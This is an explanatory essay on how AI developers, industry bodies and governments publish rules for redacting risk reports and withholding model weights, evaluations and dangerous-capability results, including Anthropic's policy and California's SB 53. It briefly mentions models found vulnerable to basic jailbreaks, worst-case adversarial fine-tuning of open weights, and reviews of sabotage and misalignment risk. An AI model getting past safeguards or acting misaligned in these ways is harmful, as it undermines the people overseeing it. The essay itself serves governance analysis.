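# Publishing the rules for withholding AI models, evaluations and dangerous-capability results

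## What does it mean to publish the rule but keep the secret?

Some companies that build advanced AI systems publish their rules for deciding what to keep from the public. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a 104-page assessment of the catastrophic risks its systems pose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) replaces Appendix 7.7 with a bracketed redaction notice, and a footnote gives public safety as the reason. A smaller redaction, in a list of the company's security controls, has a footnote giving the same reason.

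To redact is to remove a marked passage from the public version of a document. A withholding rule is the stated criterion an institution uses to decide what to keep from the public, including what to redact. Publishing that rule is a form of meta-transparency, which means openness about how an institution decides what to keep secret, rather than about the secret itself. The practice is older than AI; the United States, for example, publishes its criteria for classifying documents in an executive order.

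It is unclear whether a published rule can work as a credible commitment, meaning a promise that others have reason to believe because they would notice if the company broke it and could penalize the company for doing so. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because the best evidence that a company hid something it should have published is usually the hidden thing itself.

### What developers withhold, and why

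Developers, and the government bodies that test their models, mostly withhold model weights, evaluation materials and dangerous-capability results.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. A company that keeps its weights secret can still sell access to the model. Customers send requests to the company's computers, where the company can screen the requests and cut off users. The usual reasons for guarding weights are that a thief could misuse them without facing this screening and that they are expensive to produce. Anthropic's February report includes ten controls against theft. One limits how fast data can leave sensitive parts of the network, so that copying files of several terabytes takes longer and is easier to spot. Anthropic intends these controls to defend against most attackers without state backing,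 but not against state attackers who use novel methods.

Sometimes a developer withholds the use of a model as well as its weights. In August 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic had an internal model apparently more powerful than its best public one and did not plan to release it (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*).

Evaluation materials are the questions, answer keys and simulated tasks used to test a model. The usual worry is that the questions will end up in a model's training data, so that its next score may measure memory rather than ability. This does happen. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article in The Next Web, describes criticisms of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, including that some evaluations had leaked into training data. Tests on weapons raise a further worry, because a good set of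 questions with correct answers also partly serves as a manual.

A dangerous-capability result is a test finding on whether a model can help cause severe harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks. Developers withhold these results mainly to prevent misuse, because an attacker can learn from a precise finding which steps a model helps with. They also have a competitive reason, since rivals can learn from detailed results how strong a model is and how its maker measured it. A developer can publish the conclusion and hold back detail. Anthropic concluded in its February report that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, had high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge, and that the risk of its helping someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon was very low but not negligible.

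How much the public loses depends a good deal on what the developer withholds. People can judge a claim about risk without the model's weights, but judging it without the evaluation is harder, and without the result they can do little except trust the developer. A rule for withholding dangerous-capability results therefore needs the strongest justification.

The reasons for withholding also differ in whom they serve. A company may withhold a weapons recipe to protect everyone, or a training method to protect itself. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, contains both kinds of redaction, and footnotes label some as protecting intellectual property. Readers can't tell whether those labels are accurate.

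### Deep and shallow secrets

How much a secret should trouble outsiders depends partly on whether they know it exists. Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, gives the example of an employee whose boss has held a closed meeting about her work. The secret is shallow if she knows about the meeting but not what anyone said there, and deep if she doesn't know the meeting took place. She can ask about a shallow secret, guess at it or complain, but she can't act on a secret she doesn't know exists. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who drew the distinction in a 1988 book on private law, concluded for this reason that deep secrets are presumptively unjust.

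Pozen, a law professor, applied the idea to governments and found a division into two kinds too crude. A state has many officials and many publics, and the same secret can be deep for some people and shallow for others. Pozen therefore places secrets on a continuum and measures their depth along four dimensions.

The first is how many people know that something is being kept from them. As that number grows, leaks become more likely, and so do good guesses by people who pool what they know. Pozen also asks what sorts of people know. If only intelligence officers know of a Central Intelligence Agency plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister, they probably share a background and a habit of silence. Adding a few Justice Department lawyers would make a difference, because their first duty is to enforce the law, which forbids such killings. The third factor is how much people know: whether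 they understand that officials are concealing something, its rough outline, and how they might find out more. The fourth is when they know. Disclosure the day after the assassination would come too late for anyone to argue against it.

On this account, a secret is deep when a small group of similar officials hides its existence, so that outsiders cannot check it or influence its use. It is shallow when ordinary citizens understand that officials are denying them relevant information and have some ability to estimate its content. That is a demanding standard. A bracketed notice with the words "public safety" lets citizens know that information is being withheld but does little to help them estimate its content.

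Pozen wrote about states, which owe their citizens an account of themselves that a company may not owe its customers, but his four dimensions apply well enough to companies too. Anthropic's marked redactions are fairly shallow in how many people, and what sorts of people, have access to the hidden text. The company made the full April report available to its technical employees and to an internal Stress-Testing Team, and promised to show it to some external reviewers. The public learns only where the redactions are and, in a few words, the reason for each. Disclosure comes late for models that Anthropic uses only internally, because the company is already using them when it publishes an analysis of their risks. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks, Anthropic promises to publish that analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could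 pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed in public.

Publishing a withholding rule mainly affects how much people know. Pozen calls such rules "second-order" publicity. They keep the secret itself (the "first-order" matter) hidden, but they let people know that secrets of a certain type exist and give citizens something to debate. People get clearer notice of some secrets than of others, though. Americans expect their government to use undercover agents and to classify the agents' names. They did not expect it to conduct radiation experiments on human subjects during the Second World War, an example Pozen takes from the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson. Everyone knew that the country was at war and kept its military methods secret, but that didn't warn them of the experiments. The experiments were a shallow secret (one people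 knew existed) when described broadly as "military research", but a deep secret (one people didn't suspect) when described specifically. Pozen calls this the problem of specification and offers no general answer to it.

AI developers' rules have the same problem. A reader who finds "public safety" beside a gap in a chapter on biological weapons will suppose that the company cut something like a recipe, and will probably be right. The reader learns almost nothing from the same words beside an unexpected kind of gap. And no marking scheme can reveal an incident that nobody wrote up, because a mark can only stand for text that somebody wrote. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August 2026 report, counted the report as moderately good news on the assumption that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it".

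### The rule itself should be public

Legal scholars have reached a related principle through work on secret law, meaning rules that bind or empower officials but that the public cannot read. In *Secret Law*, Manes (2018) cites the No-Fly List as an example, because the US government kept even the basic rules for adding and removing people from the public. Manes accepts that agencies must do some of their work in secret. Hardly anyone objects when a judge seals a particular search warrant, but people would object, and should, if the government sealed the law on when the police may search.

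Manes's first principle for reform is that the scope of secret law should not itself be secret. The public would then know at least that such law exists and which matters it governs, and could press for more disclosure. Manes considers secret rules worse when they affect outsiders heavily, when nobody could have foreseen them, when the government discloses them only in vague outline, when the secrecy lasts a long time, and when it is deep in Pozen's sense.

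A developer can publish its rule for withholding information while keeping the redacted details secret, roughly as search law is public while a particular warrant is sealed. If the rule is also secret, outsiders cannot say what would count as an abuse. The parallel is imperfect because Manes wants public rules that a democratic process adopts and courts enforce, whereas developers write their own policies, and Anthropic describes its policy as a voluntary framework.

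An early statement of this idea in AI came in February 2018, when 26 authors from universities, OpenAI and other organisations published a survey of how people might use AI to do harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) argued that the field needed to rethink its norms of openness. It suggested starting with risk assessment before publication in areas of special concern, and with licensing arrangements that centralise access to a system. It also recommended bringing a wider range of stakeholders and outside experts into the discussion. Together, the two recommendations amount to a case for meta-transparency, in which researchers might publish less but should decide openly, and with others, what to withhold.

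### Five things an institution can disclose

An institution can tell the public five things about a secret without publishing it in full. They run roughly from least to most disclosure.

1. That it is withholding something. Anthropic commits itself to disclosing the existence of each redaction in the public version of a risk report. An institution that does not do even this keeps a deep secret.
2. The rule. Anthropic's policy has four grounds for redaction: legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy.
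3. How it applied the rule. The institution ties a particular gap to a particular ground, as Anthropic did in the footnote to the missing appendix.
4. Its reasons in the case. These would explain why this passage could help an attacker, say, and why a vaguer version would not do.
5. Who checked. The institution names the people who read the secret, and states what they saw and how freely they could speak about it.

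An institution can publish its rule without marking its redactions. Readers then know what kind of thing it might hide, but not whether it has hidden anything. Each actual secret may therefore be deep, even though the rule is public.

Reasons in the particular case are the hardest of the five to give, because a good reason reveals part of the secret. Explaining exactly why a paragraph about a pathogen is dangerous requires describing the danger. Anthropic aims to attach a brief justification to each redaction but warns that in many cases it will be very high-level. The August 2026 report shows why more detail can matter. Anthropic redacted one incident from it in full, and also published a Claude model's review of part of the report. According to The Next Web, the review ranked the incident among the most informative about how well the company's models are aligned, and included the argument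 that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. Citing only "public safety" or "intellectual property" would not settle such a dispute, which is about how much of the passage had to be removed.

Naming a checker reveals less of the secret, which may be why developers have turned to it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) after Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy of the report. A checker can also disclose the terms of the check. In a later METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said that Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the text, and that the published version contained no redactions.

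### Which rules can an outsider check?

Withholding rules take three forms. A fixed threshold ties a consequence to a definite fact, such as a date or a test score. A list of categories names the kinds of information that an institution may withhold. Under a balancing test, the institution weighs the harm of disclosure against the benefit in each case. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, contains all three.

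A fixed threshold is the easiest to check, provided that it depends on a public fact. Anyone with a calendar can check a promise to release a document after 90 days. Thresholds for AI models rarely depend on facts that are so easy to observe. Anthropic promises to obtain a full external review whenever a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research, which involves a doubling in the rate of AI progress. The company explains the doubling with an example. If developers ordinarily use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, effective scale grows ninefold a year. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9). However, much of the evidence on whether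 a model has caused such a doubling is held inside the company.

The other half of the test, whether a report is significantly redacted, is looser. A report meets that description if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone with only the public version could not meaningfully decide whether to agree with its conclusions. The company's chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust makes that judgement. Anthropic points out that many employees see the unredacted text and could raise concerns. Outsiders can't see it, so they can't tell whether the redactions have crossed the company's threshold.

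A list of categories lets outsiders check whether the ground a company gives for a redaction is on the list, but not whether the missing passage belongs under that ground. The check is weaker still if the list is open-ended. Anthropic says its reasons "include but are not limited to" the four it names, so it could redact on a fifth ground without breaking a promise. Some grounds are also broader than others. Personal privacy is fairly narrow, but intellectual property extends to "other confidential business information", which could cover much of what a company knows.

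A balancing test is almost impossible to check without reading the secret. In the April report, Anthropic said it cut some text because printing it would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". To disagree, a reader would need to know what the information was and what the public might have done with it. The legal scholar Jonathan Hafetz, whose work Manes cites, has observed that secret law often takes the form of fluid standards, which tend to widen official discretion. Published standards that are equally loose probably widen it too.

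Balancing still has an advantage, because a threshold or a closed list covers only the dangers its drafters foresaw, and AI developers keep meeting new ones. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers must judge whether the public redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency. They can judge this because they receive the report with almost nothing removed. The policy requires such a review only when the company's officers or overseers find that a report meets both halves of the threshold, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one.

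## What rules have AI developers and government testers published?

In April 2018, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a charter setting out its principles. OpenAI wrote that it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The charter did not include a criterion for deciding which papers to hold back.

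Ten months later, in February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. It withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk. It released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. With the May release, OpenAI listed some of the factors it had weighed, including how soon others would build the same thing and what people were doing with the versions already out. The list was a kind of balancing test, but OpenAI wrote it after its first decision and set no level of risk at which it would stop releasing versions.

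OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 in March 2023, but its technical report left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" but did not tie either reason to a particular omission, so readers couldn't tell whether it had withheld the model's size, for example, for safety or competitive reasons. It planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these reasons against the scientific value of openness, but it published no rule for how to weigh them.

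Written policies on severe risk began to appear that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025. These policies, often called frontier safety frameworks, set capability thresholds and planned responses. METR found nine elements common to the twelve, including protection of model weights and conditions for halting deployment, but no rule on what to redact. Developers wrote the frameworks mainly to decide when a model is too dangerous to release, and the frameworks cover withholding information in a paragraph or two, if at all.

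### Redacting reports and test results

Anthropic has the most detailed redaction rule of the large developers. In October 2024 it described its policy as requiring it to release key information about evaluation and deployment, "not including sensitive details", which left the company to decide what was sensitive. Section 3.5 of the current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), states that the company aims to minimise redactions and gives an open-ended list of four grounds for making them. The first, legal compliance, covers export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with third parties. Anthropic partly controls the last of these, because agreeing to keep a supplier's information confidential creates a legal reason to redact it.

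A July 2026 revision introduced the duty to disclose each redaction, a standard that Anthropic said its previous risk report already met. The same revision reduced the number of employees entitled to the unredacted report, which had previously been due to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic now promises it to at least 200 employees and gives regular-clearance staff a version with minimal redactions because, it says, some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Section 3.5 does not specify who decides on each redaction. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the report as a whole.

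Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, has a shorter rule. Meta promises a "preparedness report" with each open or closed release of a frontier model. It intends to make these reports as detailed as it can, with redactions to protect trade secrets or where legally appropriate. Unlike Anthropic, Meta does not list public safety as a reason for redaction. This may be an oversight, because Meta withholds dangerous detail elsewhere. The framework describes threat scenarios, such as small groups with little skill succeeding at complex biological work, but omits the individual steps while the company studies how to balance transparency and security. Meta also promises to explain its redactions "to the extent that we can without creating undue risk". Read literally, this would let Meta redact material without saying so if the explanation were itself dangerous.

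Meta is more specific about what a report must contain. It promises results for the model and for comparable models, the time and resources its testers spent, and any known problem that could make the tests a poor guide to real-world risk. Anthropic has a similar list for its risk reports. These lists may help outsiders more than the grounds for redaction do, because a reader can check whether a report leaves out a promised item.

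OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to redact or summarise what it publishes about results and safeguards where necessary, for instance to protect intellectual property or safety. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new laws, has no rule on redaction. It commits OpenAI to documenting its risk assessments in a model report and publishing details in system cards (the reports that accompany a model's launch) or in other reporting.

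OpenAI also describes the newer document as the "publicly available summary" of the safety framework it maintains under a European code of practice. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the full framework deals with withheld results differently. When OpenAI (2026) announced the newer document, it called the older one, the Preparedness Framework, the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

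Some results must stay secret even if a developer would prefer to publish them. OpenAI points out that much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, and concludes that nobody can fully study how useful a model would be for building one outside a classified setting.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no redaction rule either, and its section on disclosure is mostly about governments. The company defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk if nobody took precautions. If a model reaches one and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities where this will help make frontier AI safer. This may include the design and results of its evaluations, subject to concerns about confidentiality and proprietary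 material. The company may also consider telling other organisations. The section includes no promise to inform the public, or to tell governments about risks the company has mitigated.

### Withholding a model

Developers usually set a capability threshold for releasing a model, then judge whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the passages that METR quotes, has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and a model with Critical capability needs safeguards even during development. In biology, a High model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. A Critical model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without human intervention.

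The Frontier Governance Framework adds numbers to OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which includes any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI has also treated some models as over a threshold because it could not rule out that they had crossed it, even without direct evidence that they had. The numbers and this caution make the rule stricter and somewhat clearer. The decision itself is less clear, because OpenAI determines whether a model has crossed a threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and most of that evidence stays inside the company.

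Google DeepMind relies on judgement too, and says its assessments will often be partly subjective. Once a model reaches a critical level, the company will release it only if "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The factors include how widely the company plans to release the model and whether another developer already offers an equally capable one with weaker safeguards. The reasoning is that one more such model would then add little risk. The company could therefore withhold a model and release it a few months later because a rival had since released an equally capable one with weaker safeguards. Google DeepMind does not name who makes up the governance function. A commentary on the update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new section on governance thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with limited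 external accountability.

Meta names its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk as decision-makers. Either can approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Meta will deploy a model with high or critical risk only after safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

The second version of Meta's framework changed both the threshold for the critical level and what Meta must do when a model reaches it. In the first version, as METR quotes it, Meta committed to stop developing a critical model whose risk it could not mitigate. In the corresponding passage of the second version, Meta replaced that wording with a commitment to continue development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which makes it harder to say in advance what Meta must do. The threshold had depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.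 It now also covers a model whose continued development could "substantially contribute" to one, so more models may reach the critical level.

Anthropic promises to delay a model only under two conditions. The first is that it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is that every competitor with such a model can already make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will then delay until it matches their safety measures. Both conditions depend on what Anthropic knows about other companies, and it expects that it often won't know enough to be sure they apply. Outsiders know even less, so they could hardly show that Anthropic should have delayed a model.

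xAI, which makes the Grok models, has a Risk Management Framework that METR describes as unusual for its emphasis on quantitative benchmarks. METR found conditions in it for halting deployment, but none for halting development. Outsiders should find benchmark scores easier to check than judgements, but xAI says only that it "may utilize" its thresholds, metrics and procedures, so it would be hard to call ignoring one a breach.

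These rules deal mainly with when a company should hold a model back, and much less with telling the public that it has done so. Meta's preparedness reports accompany releases, and OpenAI publishes the details of its assessments when it launches a model, so a model that a company decides is too dangerous to launch would trigger neither publication. Meta also assesses the risks of models that it uses internally, but it gives a summary to the relevant authorities "as appropriate" and does not promise to publish one.

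Anthropic goes further by promising to publish an analysis of some internal models within 30 days. The promise covers models that could pose significantly greater risks through automated research or through misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. It does not cover an internal model whose only new danger is in biology. Such a model could be a deep secret in Pozen's sense, even though the policy for withholding it is public.

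Developers sometimes announce a worrying result before they release the model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a notice of 7 August, disclosed that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before and said it wanted to be transparent with the public and with security specialists. Within a day, the notice turned a deep secret (one that outsiders don't know exists) into a shallow one (one that they know exists but can't see in full). Readers can't infer from it that OpenAI would do the same next time.

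### Releasing the weights

A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Google DeepMind warns that releasing weights may also let people remove a model's safeguards. Its framework therefore recommends a security level for the weights at each critical capability level, rising to one meant for exceptional protection when a model can fully automate the work of any team of Google's AI researchers.

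Google DeepMind may accept less security than the recommendation calls for, at any critical capability level, if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". The company does not specify how large the benefits must be, who must receive them or what evidence it would need.

Meta, by contrast, said when it introduced its framework in April 2026 that the same thresholds apply whether a frontier model is open, closed or available only through a controlled interface. The kind of release still affects the assessment, because safeguards that work on Meta's own servers may stop working once someone else has the weights. If Meta later releases the weights of a closed model, it must update the preparedness report.

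Meta has since applied these rules to an open release. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced on 15 October that anyone could download the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reported that Meta said it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds of its internal risk framework. Meta wants to keep a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, proprietary, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

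The framework doesn't explain why one model is open and the other closed. Meta may release a model that passes the safety thresholds, but it can also consider "additional factors" beyond catastrophic risk, which could include profit. So when Meta withholds a model's weights, outsiders can't tell whether the model failed a safety test or was worth more as a private product. The framework also doesn't require Meta to announce its decision by a certain date. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would open the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

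Meta has promised to give an independent board, rather than its executives, the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether releases meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), an August report on remarks by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. If the board publishes its findings, outsiders would not have to rely on Meta's word that a model passed.

OpenAI used a more demanding test before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Ordinary safety tests examine a model as its developer built it, but someone with the weights can retrain it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore imitated an attacker in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They trained the larger model to be as capable as they could in biology, with access to a web browser, and in cybersecurity, with practice on hacking challenges. The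 retrained model still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that was below the High threshold in both fields. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models.

The study tied the release to a threshold that OpenAI had published in advance, and it described the method in enough detail for others to criticise. OpenAI could estimate what an attacker might achieve with the techniques of 2025, but, as with any test of this kind, it could not account for later techniques that people can use to keep retraining the same weights.

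A developer can also try to remove a dangerous ability before it releases the weights, for example by leaving material on cyberattacks out of the training data. Requiring this filtering would not limit how dangerous the released model could be, because the model might still learn to hack from ordinary programming material. A rule that set a maximum score on a hacking test would apply to the ability itself.

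### Sharing the results of biological tests

The most specific guidance on dangerous-capability results comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several of the largest developers. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers according to who should receive them.

The public tier includes the research question, the general method, the expertise of any human participants, the main findings and the study's limitations. A report on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) should include one sample question, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed. Detailed methods and fully specified threat models, which describe how an attack might proceed, are for trusted networks of government agencies, researchers and other developers. The most restricted tier holds training data,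 private test sets and specific weaknesses an attacker could exploit. This information should go only to those who need it to make decisions, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national security agency.

The Forum recommends wider sharing only when there is high confidence that it will not create a hazard, whereas Anthropic aims to minimise redactions. The difference matters when a company isn't sure whether a paragraph is dangerous, which is probably common in biology. A company following Anthropic's principle would lean towards publishing the paragraph, while one following the Forum's would lean towards withholding it.

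For eight of the 18 kinds of information, including the identity of the models tested and the main findings, the right tier can depend on the test's result. The Forum advises against naming a model if an evaluation shows that it has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk, unless the model is already public. It also reports that some experts think a developer should disclose more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the details are less hazardous and outsiders need them to check the claim. When a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may choose to publish little more than the overall level of risk.

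This guidance is sensible, but it means that public reports will be most detailed when the results are reassuring. If a company gave detailed results for its last model and gives only a risk level for the next, the obvious guess is that the new model did alarmingly well on the tests. That guess is reliable only if the company follows the guidance consistently, and a company protecting its trade secrets would publish a report with just as little detail.

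The Forum's experts disagreed about whether developers should publish how a model was enhanced before testing. Evaluators often give a model extra training or software tools because an attacker might do so too. Many experts wanted these enhancements to be public, but others feared that the details would help people misuse models. Without a consensus, the Forum put the enhancements in the middle tier. It suggests that developers could publish the number of hours they spent on the work. This would help readers judge a result, since a low score after an afternoon's effort is weak evidence that a determined group would also fail.

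The Forum writes that developers "may" share information about a weakness with a wider audience after fixing it, or "after a preset amount of time (e.g., 12 months)". This is close to a research embargo, except that sharing the information afterward is optional. The Forum describes all of its tiers as general recommendations, so a member that ignored them would not be breaking a promise.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had a stricter embargo, delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Knowing this rule could help outside researchers interpret the company's silence on a topic, but they learned of it from the press rather than from the company.

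### What government testers publish

Governments also test models, and they often see material that developers keep from the public. In February 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, said it would publish some of its evaluation results but restrict information that was proprietary, sensitive or related to national security. The category "sensitive" is broad enough to cover most of what a reader would want to know about a dangerous model. The institute also said it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the tests.

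The institute published its first results in May 2024, after testing five models from major developers. It reported that all five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It referred to the models by colours, such as Red and Purple, and did not disclose which companies had made them. Withholding the names kept attackers from picking the weakest model and also spared its maker embarrassment.

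The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has been more willing to name models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them less capable and less secure than American ones. Anyone could already download the DeepSeek weights, so withholding the models' names would have protected little. In late 2024 the centre's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, and the British institute jointly published tests of named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. These reports are examples of what the American testers will publish, but they don't state a rule for deciding what to publish. When no report appears on a new model, the public therefore can't tell whether the centre found nothing, found something too dangerous to publish, or never tested the model.

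| Institution | Object withheld | Form of rule | Who decides | What is disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Passages in risk reports | Open-ended list of four grounds | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the whole report | Each redaction, usually with a brief reason |
| OpenAI | Models whose remaining risk is too high | Capability threshold, then judgement | The company, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group | Details of the assessment when a model launches |
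| Google DeepMind | Weights of models at a critical capability level | Recommended security level, with a balancing test for open release | The company; no named officer | Relevant information to governments if a serious risk remains unmitigated |
| Meta | Details in preparedness reports | Two grounds: trade secrets and law | Director of Alignment and Risk, under the Chief AI Officer | Reasons for redactions, unless explaining them creates undue risk |
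| Frontier Model Forum | Details of biological tests | Three recommended tiers, partly dependent on results | Whoever reports the evaluation | General methods, main findings and limitations |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test methods and some results | List of categories | The institute | Selected results, sometimes without model names |

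## What must a developer say by law about what it redacts?

Developers wrote most of their redaction rules voluntarily, but governments have begun to regulate redaction. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It lets developers redact the documents it requires them to publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. New York has passed a very similar law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union relies more on its regulator, which receives a much fuller report than the public does.

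### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, third-party assessment and the security of unreleased weights, but none of these is a rule for deciding what to redact.

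A large developer must also comply with its own framework, and California can seek a penalty if it doesn't. If a company voluntarily put a redaction rule in its framework, the state could therefore enforce it. The company could still change the rule, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no such rule for the state to enforce.

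When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that includes summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

The developer may redact either document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. This list is closed, unlike the one in Anthropic's voluntary policy. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of a redaction, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It can therefore be vague where a precise description would reveal the information being protected. Read literally, the wording might even allow the developer to say nothing if disclosing that a redaction exists were itself dangerous.

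A larger gap in the law is that developers have to explain only their redactions. A developer that writes a paragraph about its test methods and then blacks it out must account for the missing text, but it owes no explanation if it leaves the methods out of its summary from the start. SB 53 thus gives companies some reason to write less. The duty to explain also covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law, which seems to exclude a risk report that it publishes voluntarily.

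The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. This preserves the evidence for a later dispute, but SB 53 does not give the state's attorney general a specific right to see it, so the attorney general has to rely on general powers of investigation, such as subpoenas. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53 shortly before it passed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

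SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. If a company reported that a risk was low and redacted a test result showing otherwise, the attorney general could argue that the published part was misleading. The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

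A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses only internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The Assembly committee noted that legislators had removed the assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements late in the process. As a result, state officials may know about a dangerous internal model that the public doesn't know exists.

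### Employees who have read the full text

Employees can compare a redacted report with the original, which makes them important to enforcement. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee with reasonable cause to believe that a redaction was unnecessary could probably report it under this protection, since an unnecessary redaction would violate the law.

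The protection covers reports to the attorney general, to federal authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. It applies to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. If a covered employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

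Legislators removed contractors from the protection before the bill passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that this excludes third parties such as auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. The omission is serious because these reviewers may be among the few people outside the company who have read the unredacted text.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and only large developers are liable for them. The maximum is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, under which auditors might have routinely compared the public texts with the full ones.

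### New York and the European Union

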